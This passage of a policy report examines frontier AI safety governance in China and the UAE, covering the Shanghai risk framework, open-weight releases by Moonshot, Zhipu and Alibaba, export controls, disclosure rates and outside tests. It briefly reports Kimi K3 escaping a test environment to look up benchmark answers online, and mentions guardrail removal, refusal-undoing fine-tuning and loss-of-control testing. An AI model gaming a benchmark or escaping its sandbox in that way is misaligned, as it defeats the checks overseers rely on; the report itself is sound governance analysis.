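No commercial developer is known to have adopted the framework to govern its own models. A publication page for Zhou at Tsinghua University describes the first testing report as "Adopted by international AI safety institutions" but does not name any. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says the laboratory requires tests for extreme risks before release, but the laboratory can only recommend such tests to companies.

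Zhipu has come closest to adopting the framework. Three of the eight contributors to the open-weight companion of November 2026 work at Zhipu, and the other five at Concordia AI. In it, Tse and colleagues use the red and yellow lines from version 2.0 of the framework, which has red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Zhipu has thus endorsed a set of thresholds, though nothing in its survey answers earlier in the year suggested that it would.

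The companion does not fulfil Zhipu's Seoul promise, though. It makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Zhipu to follow them. It also does not place any GLM model in a zone or identify who at the company would decide to withhold one. Its list of risks leaves out loss of control, on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes that risk worse. That is defensible in a document about open weights, but Zhipu would need to cover the risk elsewhere.

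Tse and colleagues also make the thresholds more flexible by adding a fourth consideration, societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the other three exceeds what society can absorb. Better cyber defences could therefore make a given model acceptable to release. But people everywhere can download open weights, including in countries with weak defences, and the companion does not settle whose resilience should count.

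DeepSeek's three-tier risk policy covers nearly the same dangers as version 2.0, but so does the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. DeepSeek could have taken its list from either source or from American frameworks, so the overlap may not be another sign of version 2.0's influence.

Companies also get different advice from CAICT, which has more influence over them than the laboratory does. In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term, but advised long-term monitoring. It also said that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese tests emphasise compliance with domestic laws and values. Deception, uncontrolled research and self-replication make up three of the seven areas the laboratory tests, so a company that followed CAICT's priorities would have little reason to copy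 the laboratory's tests.

### Setting the lines and marking the test

The people who set the framework's lines also judged whether models had crossed them. Chen's co-authors include Zhou, as well as Duan Yawen and Wang Weibing of Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework. They had an interest in showing that their method worked, and they could revise a line that produced inconvenient results, though none of this suggests that anyone distorted a result.

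American developers have a stronger version of the same conflict of interest, because they lose money when their own model fails. The laboratory had no commercial stake in DeepSeek's or OpenAI's results. It does build models, including SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model it announced at the same conference, but it tested none of them in either report. Testing its own models would have better shown how a developer should use the framework.

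Outsiders can rerun much of the laboratory's work. It used public benchmarks and evaluation software, including a tool built by the British government's AI Security Institute, and its project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, links to a toolkit with more than 25 safety datasets. Chen and colleagues call their boundaries preliminary, and *Towards AI-45° Law* calls for scientific consensus on where such boundaries should be.

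These answers deal with errors in the scores better than with the choice of thresholds. If another team reran the CyBench challenges and got the same results, it would still have to accept the laboratory's judgement about how many solved challenges amount to an early warning. Tse and colleagues recommend third-party audits for open models that exceed the proprietary frontier. An outside body would meet the objection more fully if it set the thresholds as well as checking the results.

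### The World Internet Conference proposal

Even an undisputed red-zone rating would not stop a release unless the developer agreed. In late 2025 Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed giving the State Council, China's cabinet, the power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses existential risks, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

A proposal released at the World Internet Conference in November 2025 would extend such powers across borders. The Cyberspace Administration organises the conference, China's highest-profile forum on internet governance. Yi Zeng, the Beijing researcher who later helped grade Zhipu for the Future of Life Institute, led the proposal with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. About 40 experts from Chinese and foreign institutions contributed.

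They argued that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border testing of frontier models, and that the United Nations should be at the centre of a broader system. Countries would agree on which uncontrollable risks could threaten human survival, and jointly restrict AI in sensitive fields such as missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Shared testing platforms would provide early warning. If a platform detected a catastrophic risk, emergency protocols could suspend dangerous experiments and halt a model's deployment.

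This would supply testers who did not write the thresholds and someone other than the developer with authority to order a halt, both of which the Shanghai framework lacks. But the proposal depends on governments giving outsiders access to their companies' most valuable models, and none has shown much willingness to do that. China's leaders did not take up the proposal at the conference. Official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety, and Concordia AI concluded that experts, not senior politicians, were driving the subject there.

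The organisers continued the work. In March 2026 the World Internet Conference (2026) announced a series of annual reports on frontier AI safety and governance, with the first due at that year's summit in Wuzhen. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published that November, matches the plan in title and timing. It assesses how ready frontier AI governance is and includes a chapter on mechanisms for a coordinated response.

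## Open-weight releases by Chinese developers

An emergency order to halt a dangerous model, like the one in the World Internet Conference proposal, works only while the developer controls the model. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts, strengthen safeguards or switch the model off, but it has none of these powers over a copy that someone else has downloaded. Zhipu's twelve-hour worldwide rollback, for example, cannot affect downloaded copies of GLM-5.3.

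### Why the decision has to come before release

People who download a model can remove its refusals. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), published in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, discusses "abliterated" open-weight models, which have had their guardrails removed. Some users will run a model this way, so a developer planning an open release needs to know what its model can do without refusals.

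Other developers can make an open-weight model more capable after its release. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 solved 39 tasks within six hours and GLM-5.3 solved 130. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-funded laboratory with a lot of computing power and skill could have attempted the same improvement. A careful framework would include an estimate of what others could add to a model as well as what it can do on release day.

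A developer that hosts its model can still respond if it finds, months after launch, that the model has crossed a capability threshold. Once the weights are public it is too late, so the developer has to act before release by delaying the weights while it tests, training the model to lack the dangerous ability, or keeping the weights closed. In the second half of 2026, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba each took one of these steps, although Alibaba did not present its choice as a safety measure.

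| Model | Hosted launch | Weights | Safety reason the company gave | Commercial reason that also fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July | 27 July | None for the delay | Partners needed time to prepare to host it |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 14 August | Promised two weeks later, now public | Hacking ability grew faster than expected | Paid access while demand was highest |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 23 October | 4 November | Open weights should not push hacking ability past the frontier | The cuts spared the coding skills that customers pay for |
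| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | 16 November | Closed | None for closing the weights | Alibaba sells cloud services |

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI uploaded Kimi K3's weights a day ahead of schedule, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). In *Kimi K3*, the company had attributed the wait for the weights to technical coordination with hosting partners. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* (2026) reports that the weights came with a restrictive licence. Moonshot also sought a share of the revenue of outside companies that host the model, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026).

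British and American government testers soon found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, though it was well behind the best American models, according to NIST, the US standards agency. In August the model escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

Moonshot then improved K3 with much more post-training, and the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this unintended gain to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. Before the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

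Moonshot also measured how much the cuts reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, which developers rarely do in public. In its internal test, an AI agent receives a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent succeeds if it makes the program run code of the agent's choosing despite the usual defences. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0 per cent. Its predecessor, K3, solved 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

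Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57 points over K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Hacking probably relies so heavily on ordinary programming skills that a developer can't remove much hacking ability without making the model worse at coding.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said K3.1 Pro was still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. In its tests, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent, ahead of the released K3.1 Pro but behind the version Moonshot had before it reduced the model's hacking ability.

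This is a release rule, which most Chinese developers have not offered, but like DeepSeek's tiers it moves with the frontier, so the level of risk it accepts can gradually rise. It also treats hosted and downloadable models with the same score as equivalent, even though a hosted model's developer can check who is using it and block them.

Moonshot probably lost few customers because of the cuts. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it reported 65.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro and 66.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot also had political reasons to look careful. A week earlier the Chinese government had proposed export controls on AI for malware and for finding software flaws, and in July the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. The reduction is real, but these motives make it harder to predict whether Moonshot would accept a cut that hurt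 its main product.

### GLM-5.3

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights and planned to spend two weeks testing and strengthening its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Zhipu writes in the model card that this ability "developed faster than we expected". The model improved most in the later steps of an attack. It was still far behind the American lead, solving 130 ExploitGym tasks while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293.

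OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this permanent restriction with Zhipu's temporary one, a two-week delay. Such a delay can give a developer time to find faults and train in better refusals, but refusals are the safeguard that users of open weights can most easily remove. Moonshot's approach is harder to undo, because someone who wants the missing skills has to train them back in. It's also hard to tell what Zhipu's delay achieved, because none of the 16 benchmarks in the model card measures whether the model refuses harmful requests.

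The commercial explanation, one of two reported by the software company MindStudio, is that Zhipu could charge for access while demand was highest, before anyone could run the model for free. The length of the delay doesn't help to decide between them, because Moonshot waited eleven days to release K3's weights without giving any safety reason, only three days less than the fortnight Zhipu planned.

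Zhipu also had strong reasons not to wait much longer. Its shares jumped when it opened GLM-5.2 in June, according to the South China Morning Post. Li Zixuan, its director of product strategy, has said that the company must be open to enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API" (the interface through which customers send requests to a hosted model). For two weeks, caution and revenue favored the same choice, so a six-month delay would have been far better evidence of how Zhipu weighs one against the other.

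### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max only through its own services. It had also kept earlier Max models closed, including the strongest version of Qwen 3.6. According to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch, Qwen3.8-Max in August was the first Max model with public weights. The closed release of Qwen4-Max is therefore closer to a return to Alibaba's earlier practice than to the break suggested by the headline of Stan (2026), *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

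The launch announcement does not explain why the weights are closed, though it includes a promise to open smaller Qwen4 models. Alibaba strengthened the model's safety measures after a series of incidents raised concern about cyber risks from open-weight models, according to a Bloomberg story carried in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026), in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*. That report is about safeguards and does not establish why Alibaba withheld the weights.

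The commercial case is much clearer. Alibaba is a huge cloud provider, so it can host its own model and sell other services to the customers it attracts. Chinese media reported a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release weights in full and managers who put more emphasis on API revenue. Alibaba also launched Qwen4-Max with lower API prices, including 25 per cent less for input than Qwen3.8-Max, which suggests that it wanted to win business on its own platform.

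Whatever the motive, Qwen4-Max is the only one of the four models that its developer could still withdraw.

### Xi's endorsement and the export controls

In a speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's launch, Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He then spoke about keeping AI secure and controllable, and closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster warns against reading the speech as unconditional support for openness, and thinks the government wants both openness and control but has not decided how to balance them.

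Open weights help Beijing in several ways. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a downloaded model offline, so no foreign supplier can cut them off. Webster doubts that officials worry much about dissidents using the models, because the best ones need expensive hardware and the authorities can trace anyone who tries to reach a large audience on the Chinese internet.

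Chinese officials worry about losing advanced technology. From June the commerce ministry held closed-door talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

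The draft that followed on 16 October was narrower. It would add 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The proposed bans include AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. They also cover large models trained on China's core national data and high-performance agents built for defence or critical infrastructure, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would be restricted, so companies would need a licence to export it.

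A ministry spokesperson explained to Xinhua's reporters how the draft would treat the different ways in which Chinese models go abroad.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Exempt |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence, issued almost on application |
| Access through an API, app, website or hosted software | Outside the controls |
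| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Restricted model installed locally overseas | Needs an export licence |
| Restricted model on the company's own overseas cloud | Automatic licence |

The draft offers the quick licence for open releases, which anyone can use, including criminals, but requires the full licence for private installations, which may serve one known customer. A rule designed to prevent misuse would probably do nearly the opposite. The draft makes more sense as a way to stop valuable technology leaving China quietly while protecting the open releases that have served Chinese companies well.

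The ban on malicious code technology could still affect open models. The spokesperson did not say whether it covers general-purpose models that can write working attacks, such as K3.1 Pro, or only tools built for that purpose. It seems more likely to cover only such tools, since the spokesperson said the vast majority of AI technology would remain free to export. Until the ministries finish the revision, their announcement requires companies to register before transferring or licensing the listed technologies abroad. Public comment closed on 15 November, and no final version is known to have appeared by early December.

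Legal scholars have proposed controls that look more like safety thresholds. In May, at a discussion convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of control. Developers would file basic open-source technology with regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology central to national security would, in principle, stay closed or be opened only in a tightly controlled setting.

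Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that no one may release as open weights. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the vulnerability test would have blocked the release of both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chen's proposal would more likely have sent them to a security assessment, whose criteria do not yet exist.

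By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining tiered control to a general audience. Cheung and Wang see this as a sign of growing support, but neither proposal has reached legislation.

### The argument over open weights

Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. This matters in China, where companies disclose little about their own testing. But outsiders can inspect the weights only after release, when their findings can no longer affect the decision to release them. A developer could get much of the same benefit by giving independent testers early access, and could then use the results in making that decision.

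Moonshot mainly argues that open models help defence by letting more organisations find and fix holes in their own software, including old systems that few people check. Critics can reply that attackers get the same tool on the same day, and that old systems are often the slowest to receive repairs. Anthropic handled this problem by first giving its Mythos model only to organisations it trusted, so that they could strengthen their defences. That gives defenders a head start, but it lets one company and, as it turned out, one government choose the defenders. In June 2026 Anthropic abruptly suspended its two leading models, citing an American export control directive. A foreign hospital that relied on those models for its security would have had no say, whereas nobody can take back weights that it has already downloaded.

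The same reasoning supports open weights for poorer countries. Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025, and developers in Africa and Latin America have adopted them quickly. Webster's point about hardware weakens this argument for the largest models, because running one at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment. Many users in poorer countries would gain more from the smaller models, which Alibaba still plans to open and which are much less dangerous. A local company could host a large open model for a whole country, but its customers would depend on that host, and perhaps also on China. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt Chinese open models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them.

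The main argument against open weights is that they allow misuse nobody can reverse. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, since most people lack the computing power to use the largest models on a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones. Webster adds that attackers also need skill and a motive. These points are more reassuring about hostile states than about criminal gangs, who could rent computing power or find a host that doesn't vet its customers. They also concern threats to China, while a model released there can harm people anywhere.

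Biological weapons are a harder case, because a single success could be catastrophic. The reply is that developers can leave dangerous information out of the training data. In Moonshot's experiment, this had a modest effect on hacking. It might work better for pathogens, because knowledge of them overlaps less with the coding skills that developers want to keep. Moonshot and Zhipu publicly cited hacking as the reason for their precautions, so their releases provide no evidence on whether it does.

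Defenders of a release can point out that similar models are already available. When K3.1 Pro came out, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was better at writing attacks, at least on Moonshot's test, so K3.1 Pro may have added little danger. But the next developer can then point to K3.1 Pro, which is risk creep again. Chinese officials may be relying on a version of this argument, since several Chinese experts told Webster that American laboratories would probably encounter new dangers first, giving Beijing time to block a release. Chinese models are three to six months behind, so the warning would be short, and it would not help with weights already in circulation.

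## What Chinese developers disclose and what outside tests find

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to look for dangers beforehand, but Chinese developers rarely publish what they find. SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, looked for safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published results to only 31 specific models, or 3.6 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

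The nine companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun, a Shanghai start-up. The table sorts their releases by what the public could read about each one. The figures of 13 and 22 are differences between SemiAnalysis's totals.

| What the company had published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on safety | 813 | 94.9% |
| Something on safety, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
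| A safety result that appeared after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| A safety result by the day of launch | 9 | 1.1% |

*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, describes the 3.6 per cent as the share of releases "accompanied by" a safety report. That wording is generous, since most of the 31 results appeared after the models were already available.

### How to read the count

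SemiAnalysis measured what companies publish, and a company can test a model without telling anyone. Most of these companies must do some testing, because China requires developers that launch a public chatbot to check it for content security and report to the regulator. Many of the 813 models with no public disclosure therefore probably went through a content security test. It is unknown whether they were also tested for their ability to help with pathogens or cyberattacks.

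Chinese companies also have a reason to withhold bad results. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, reported in 2025 that they tend not to publicise risks because regulators and investors are reluctant to accept a model that looks risky. If that is right, a company could do careful work on severe risks and still be counted as silent, and the public would lack the information to distinguish it from a company that did nothing.

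The count also gives every release the same weight. A developer that published a thorough report on its flagship and nothing on nine small variants would score 10 per cent, although the flagship poses most of the danger. The count starts in 2021, years before any Chinese company had made a public promise about severe risks, so a single total can't show whether recent releases do better.

SemiAnalysis's figures cover no American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic normally publish test results with their flagship models, so a count of flagships would very probably favour them. American companies might do much less well in a count of everything they have released since 2021, including small and experimental models. Without that count, the 3.6 per cent figure can't show how far China lags.

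### Tencent's system card

A system card is a document published with a model that reports its capability and safety tests. Tencent published an 81-page system card for Hy4, the language model it launched on 4 November 2026. Thorbecke reports that the card includes evaluations of frontier risks by independent testers, and that Tencent is the first major Chinese AI company to publish any. She does not name the testers or give their results. The card is therefore good evidence that Tencent has become more open, but not yet evidence that Hy4 is safe.

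Tencent did not have Hy4's system card ready on launch day. Tencent (2026) promised the weights and system cards "in the coming days", so by SemiAnalysis's stricter measure Hy4 would not have had a safety result at launch. For an open-weight model, though, the day the weights come out matters more. If Tencent published the card with the weights or before them, people could read about the risks before downloading the model. They could already download an earlier version, *Hy4 Preview*, which Tencent had put on a public model-sharing site.

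Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to reduce the risk of misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026). Moonshot took broadly the same approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it has some experimental support. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data from the start resisted later tampering far better than models that developers had patched afterwards, with no loss on unrelated tasks.

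They also describe two limits of filtering. A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for instance through a search tool, and researchers have not established which training material produces which abilities. The second limit is serious for cyberattacks, because Moonshot's filtering left most of the hacking ability in place. Removing security data seems poorly suited to reducing biological risk, unless Tencent filtered biological material as well.

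### DeepSeek's outside assessment of V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control, Thorbecke reports, but she doesn't give the assessor's name, method or conclusion. The choice to test for loss of control is still surprising, since a company under pressure only from regulators would have had more reason to pay for a test of political content.

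V4 Pro's weights were already public in April 2026, when American government testers were examining them, and Thorbecke places the news that DeepSeek had commissioned the assessment in the autumn. A bad result at that point could have changed the next model but not V4 Pro. The assessment may have served as a trial run for DeepSeek's December risk policy, since that policy covers loss of control, but this is a guess.

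Tse and colleagues propose only lighter requirements for open models well below the frontier, so by their standards DeepSeek may have done more than it needed to. But they also want auditors of open models to have full access to the weights and to test what the model can do after deliberate tampering. A commissioned assessment that only prompted the model as released would not meet that standard.

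Zhipu has also moved toward outside testing. Earlier in the year it reported no independent tests for dangerous capabilities, but vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before its general launch in August, according to Tse and colleagues.

Counting both Hy4 and V4 Pro as models with a published result would raise SemiAnalysis's percentage only from 3.6 to about 3.8 per cent. Outside results for the next flagships from Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot would be a better sign of change.

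### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) based this on combined results from a suite of benchmarks, comparing the strongest public American and Chinese models over time. DeepSeek had rated its model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, eight months before the test.

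Companies exaggerate their benchmark scores for commercial reasons, which is less worrying for safety than understating a model's abilities. Under DeepSeek's new risk policy, however, the company's own estimate helps decide which tier a model falls into. V4 Pro would have looked like a frontier model by DeepSeek's figures but not by CAISI's. DeepSeek now has a reason to claim a high score in its marketing and a lower one in its risk review, so the policy would be more credible if an outsider supplied the number.

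CAISI's findings on safeguards are much worse for Chinese developers. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and describes the safeguards as consistently weak. In one test, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance and investment frauds. Comparable American models refused nearly all of the same requests.

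There are reasons to be cautious about these sources. The *Just Security* commentary argues for restricting Chinese AI, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls against China. CAISI's reports also examine whether models follow the Communist Party's views, which has little to do with hacking or fraud. But anyone can download the models and repeat the test, so invented results would be easy to detect.

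The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 had similar results, finding weak safeguards and a lag of about six months. The two lags are close enough that the difference may come from the choice of tests. Neither lag is a reason for complacency, because a model eight months behind the frontier with no working refusals can be more useful to a scammer than a stronger model that declines to help.

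Chinese testers have reached a similar conclusion about safeguards. Concordia AI reported that CAICT evaluated coding models in 2025 and found that most lacked sufficient protection against misuse for cyberattacks. CAICT has reason to present Chinese developers favorably, so its agreement with CAISI is more persuasive than either result alone.

When a model's weights are open, Tse and colleagues point out, its answers to test questions show only the least that a determined user could get out of it. A few harmful training examples can undo the model's refusals, and an attacker can have the model itself write them. Weak refusals therefore matter most for people without the skill to do this, including a great many fraudsters. For a capable attacker, what the model can do matters much more, and outside testers have published less about the capabilities of Chinese models than about their refusals.

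### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

Concordia AI repeatedly tests leading models and gives each a risk index in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an account of its 2025 results, reports that the risk indices reached record highs in all four areas over the previous year.

| Risk area | Rise in the highest index over the year |
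|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

These figures show the worst score any model has received so far, so they can never fall. They would still rise if one company released a reckless model while every other company improved. This is a reasonable way to track severe risks, since one bad open model is enough to do harm, but it doesn't describe the typical model.

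The results for individual companies are more varied. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk in all four areas. The risk from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose sharply early on and then fell, at least in cyber offence. So the Chinese developers' models did not simply become more dangerous as they became more capable. MiniMax seems to have improved along with the others, although it has published almost nothing about its safety work.

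Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that, as of the first quarter, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. This fits developers' incentives. Customers, regulators and foreign governments complain when a model helps a criminal, but hardly anyone outside the research institutes has yet complained that a model might resist shutdown.

In August, Concordia AI reported a severalfold rise in the indices, which calls for caution because it came so soon after misuse safeguards had seemed to be improving. New models became much better at hacking over the summer, as GLM-5.3's results on ExploitGym suggest. But the rise also coincided with a new version of the platform, and any change in the tests or scoring would make the old and new figures hard to compare.

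Thorbecke describes loss-of-control tests by another Chinese group, a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University. The laboratory found the basic building blocks of the problem in five leading open-weight models and showed that testers can measure them. These building blocks are far from an actual escape, but the finding weakens the argument that the risk is too speculative for a developer to test.

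### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Unlike these tests, the institute's 2026 index relies largely on published policies, research, news reports and companies' own disclosures, plus a survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Seven outside reviewers used this material to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. A company with good private practices and a poor public record would therefore get a poor grade.

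Three of the nine companies are Chinese. Zhipu answered the survey, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Some companies outside China also did poorly. Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral did not respond either, and xAI's D for safety frameworks was barely above Zhipu's D-.

The leading American companies also did badly in one category, existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping very capable systems under control. It was the weakest category across the industry. The institute acknowledged that companies were studying models' inner workings, monitoring their written reasoning and adding provisions on loss of control, but judged that none of this would reliably contain a sufficiently capable system. The institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk, so its reviewers may grade more strictly than others would. That should affect all nine companies alike, so it matters less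 for comparisons between them.

For China, the larger problem is that the evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before Zhipu brought in its security partners and before DeepSeek published its risk policy. Tencent, Moonshot, ByteDance and MiniMax are not among the nine companies, although Tencent's system card is the fullest Chinese disclosure of the year.

### Which promises the findings test

Seven of the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count signed the AIIA commitments, and of these only Zhipu and MiniMax also signed the Seoul commitments. Moonshot and StepFun signed neither, so Moonshot did not break either set of commitments, however poorly Kimi K3's safeguards performed. For the other seven, the table matches each finding to the most relevant clause.

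| Promise | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AIIA: red-team models before each release | A DeepSeek model helped with every hacking and scam request; CAICT found most coding models poorly protected | No proof of a breach, because the text sets no pass mark |
| AIIA: disclose safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks | No safety disclosure for 813 of 857 releases | Probably poor compliance, though many releases came before the pledge |
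| AIIA: take appropriate measures when releasing open models | Tencent limited Hy4's cybersecurity training data | Tencent has a good case that it complied |
| AIIA: study uncontrollable elements in agents and robots | DeepSeek commissioned a loss-of-control assessment of V4 Pro | Close to the promise, which concerns agents more than models |
| Seoul: explain what part outsiders play in testing | Zhipu reported no independent tests, then used security partners for GLM-5.3 | Zhipu arguably complied both times |
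| Seoul: set thresholds and publish a framework | Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax is known to have done so | A clear failure |

Outside tests can prove little about whether developers keep the AIIA commitments, as the red-teaming clause shows. CAISI's result suggests that the model's safeguards are weak, but it can't show whether DeepSeek's testers never tried such requests or tried them and accepted the risk. Neither would clearly break the red-teaming commitment.

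The disclosure clause is easier to apply, and the evidence against the signatories is strongest here. Companies that signed in December 2024 agreed to tell the public about their models' risks. Measuring how well they have done so would require splitting SemiAnalysis's total at that date and counting only the seven signatories. Some could argue that a paragraph in a service agreement satisfies the clause, which doesn't require test results. That defence is less convincing because the researchers found 813 releases with no safety disclosure at all.

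Tencent and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but both have publicly disclosed that they involved outsiders in assessing severe risks. Zhipu signed but has published no thresholds that an outside test could check.

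## G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has published thresholds that an outsider could, in principle, test a model against, which Zhipu has not done. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 alongside the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in the same city. G42 published its framework four days before the Paris summit opened. TII has published nothing comparable.

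### Two developers close to the state

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42's investors include Microsoft and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. The G42 company Inception developed the Arabic language model Jais with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the American chipmaker Cerebras. In September 2025, G42 and the university launched K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models.

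TII, which makes the Falcon models, belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. Falcon-40B was among the strongest open-weight models when it came out in 2023. Neither TII nor G42 is now known for frontier models.

Signatories are meant to consult their home governments on thresholds. The UAE government already has a role within G42 and TII, so its advice is less of an independent check than a home government's advice would be at Anthropic or Naver.

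### The thresholds and the tests

G42's framework sets thresholds for biological and cyber capabilities. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage, according to METR, which reproduces much of the framework's text.

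The first half of the biological threshold is fairly easy to test, because it specifies the kind of person to recruit for an uplift trial. The cyber threshold is less specific. It covers attacks on both an unprotected server and a well-defended bank, and two testers could easily disagree about what counts as "powerful" or "critical".

G42 also wants safeguards for biological design tools, specialised models that help scientists design molecules such as proteins. It admits that researchers know less about how to test these. The subject is relevant to G42's own work, which the company says ranges from molecular biology to space exploration.

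The framework has no threshold for loss of control, although G42's publicity suggests that it does. G42 (2025) listed "autonomous decision-making risks" among those covered by the framework's thresholds when it announced the framework, and repeated this in October. The summary on G42's website lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible additions.

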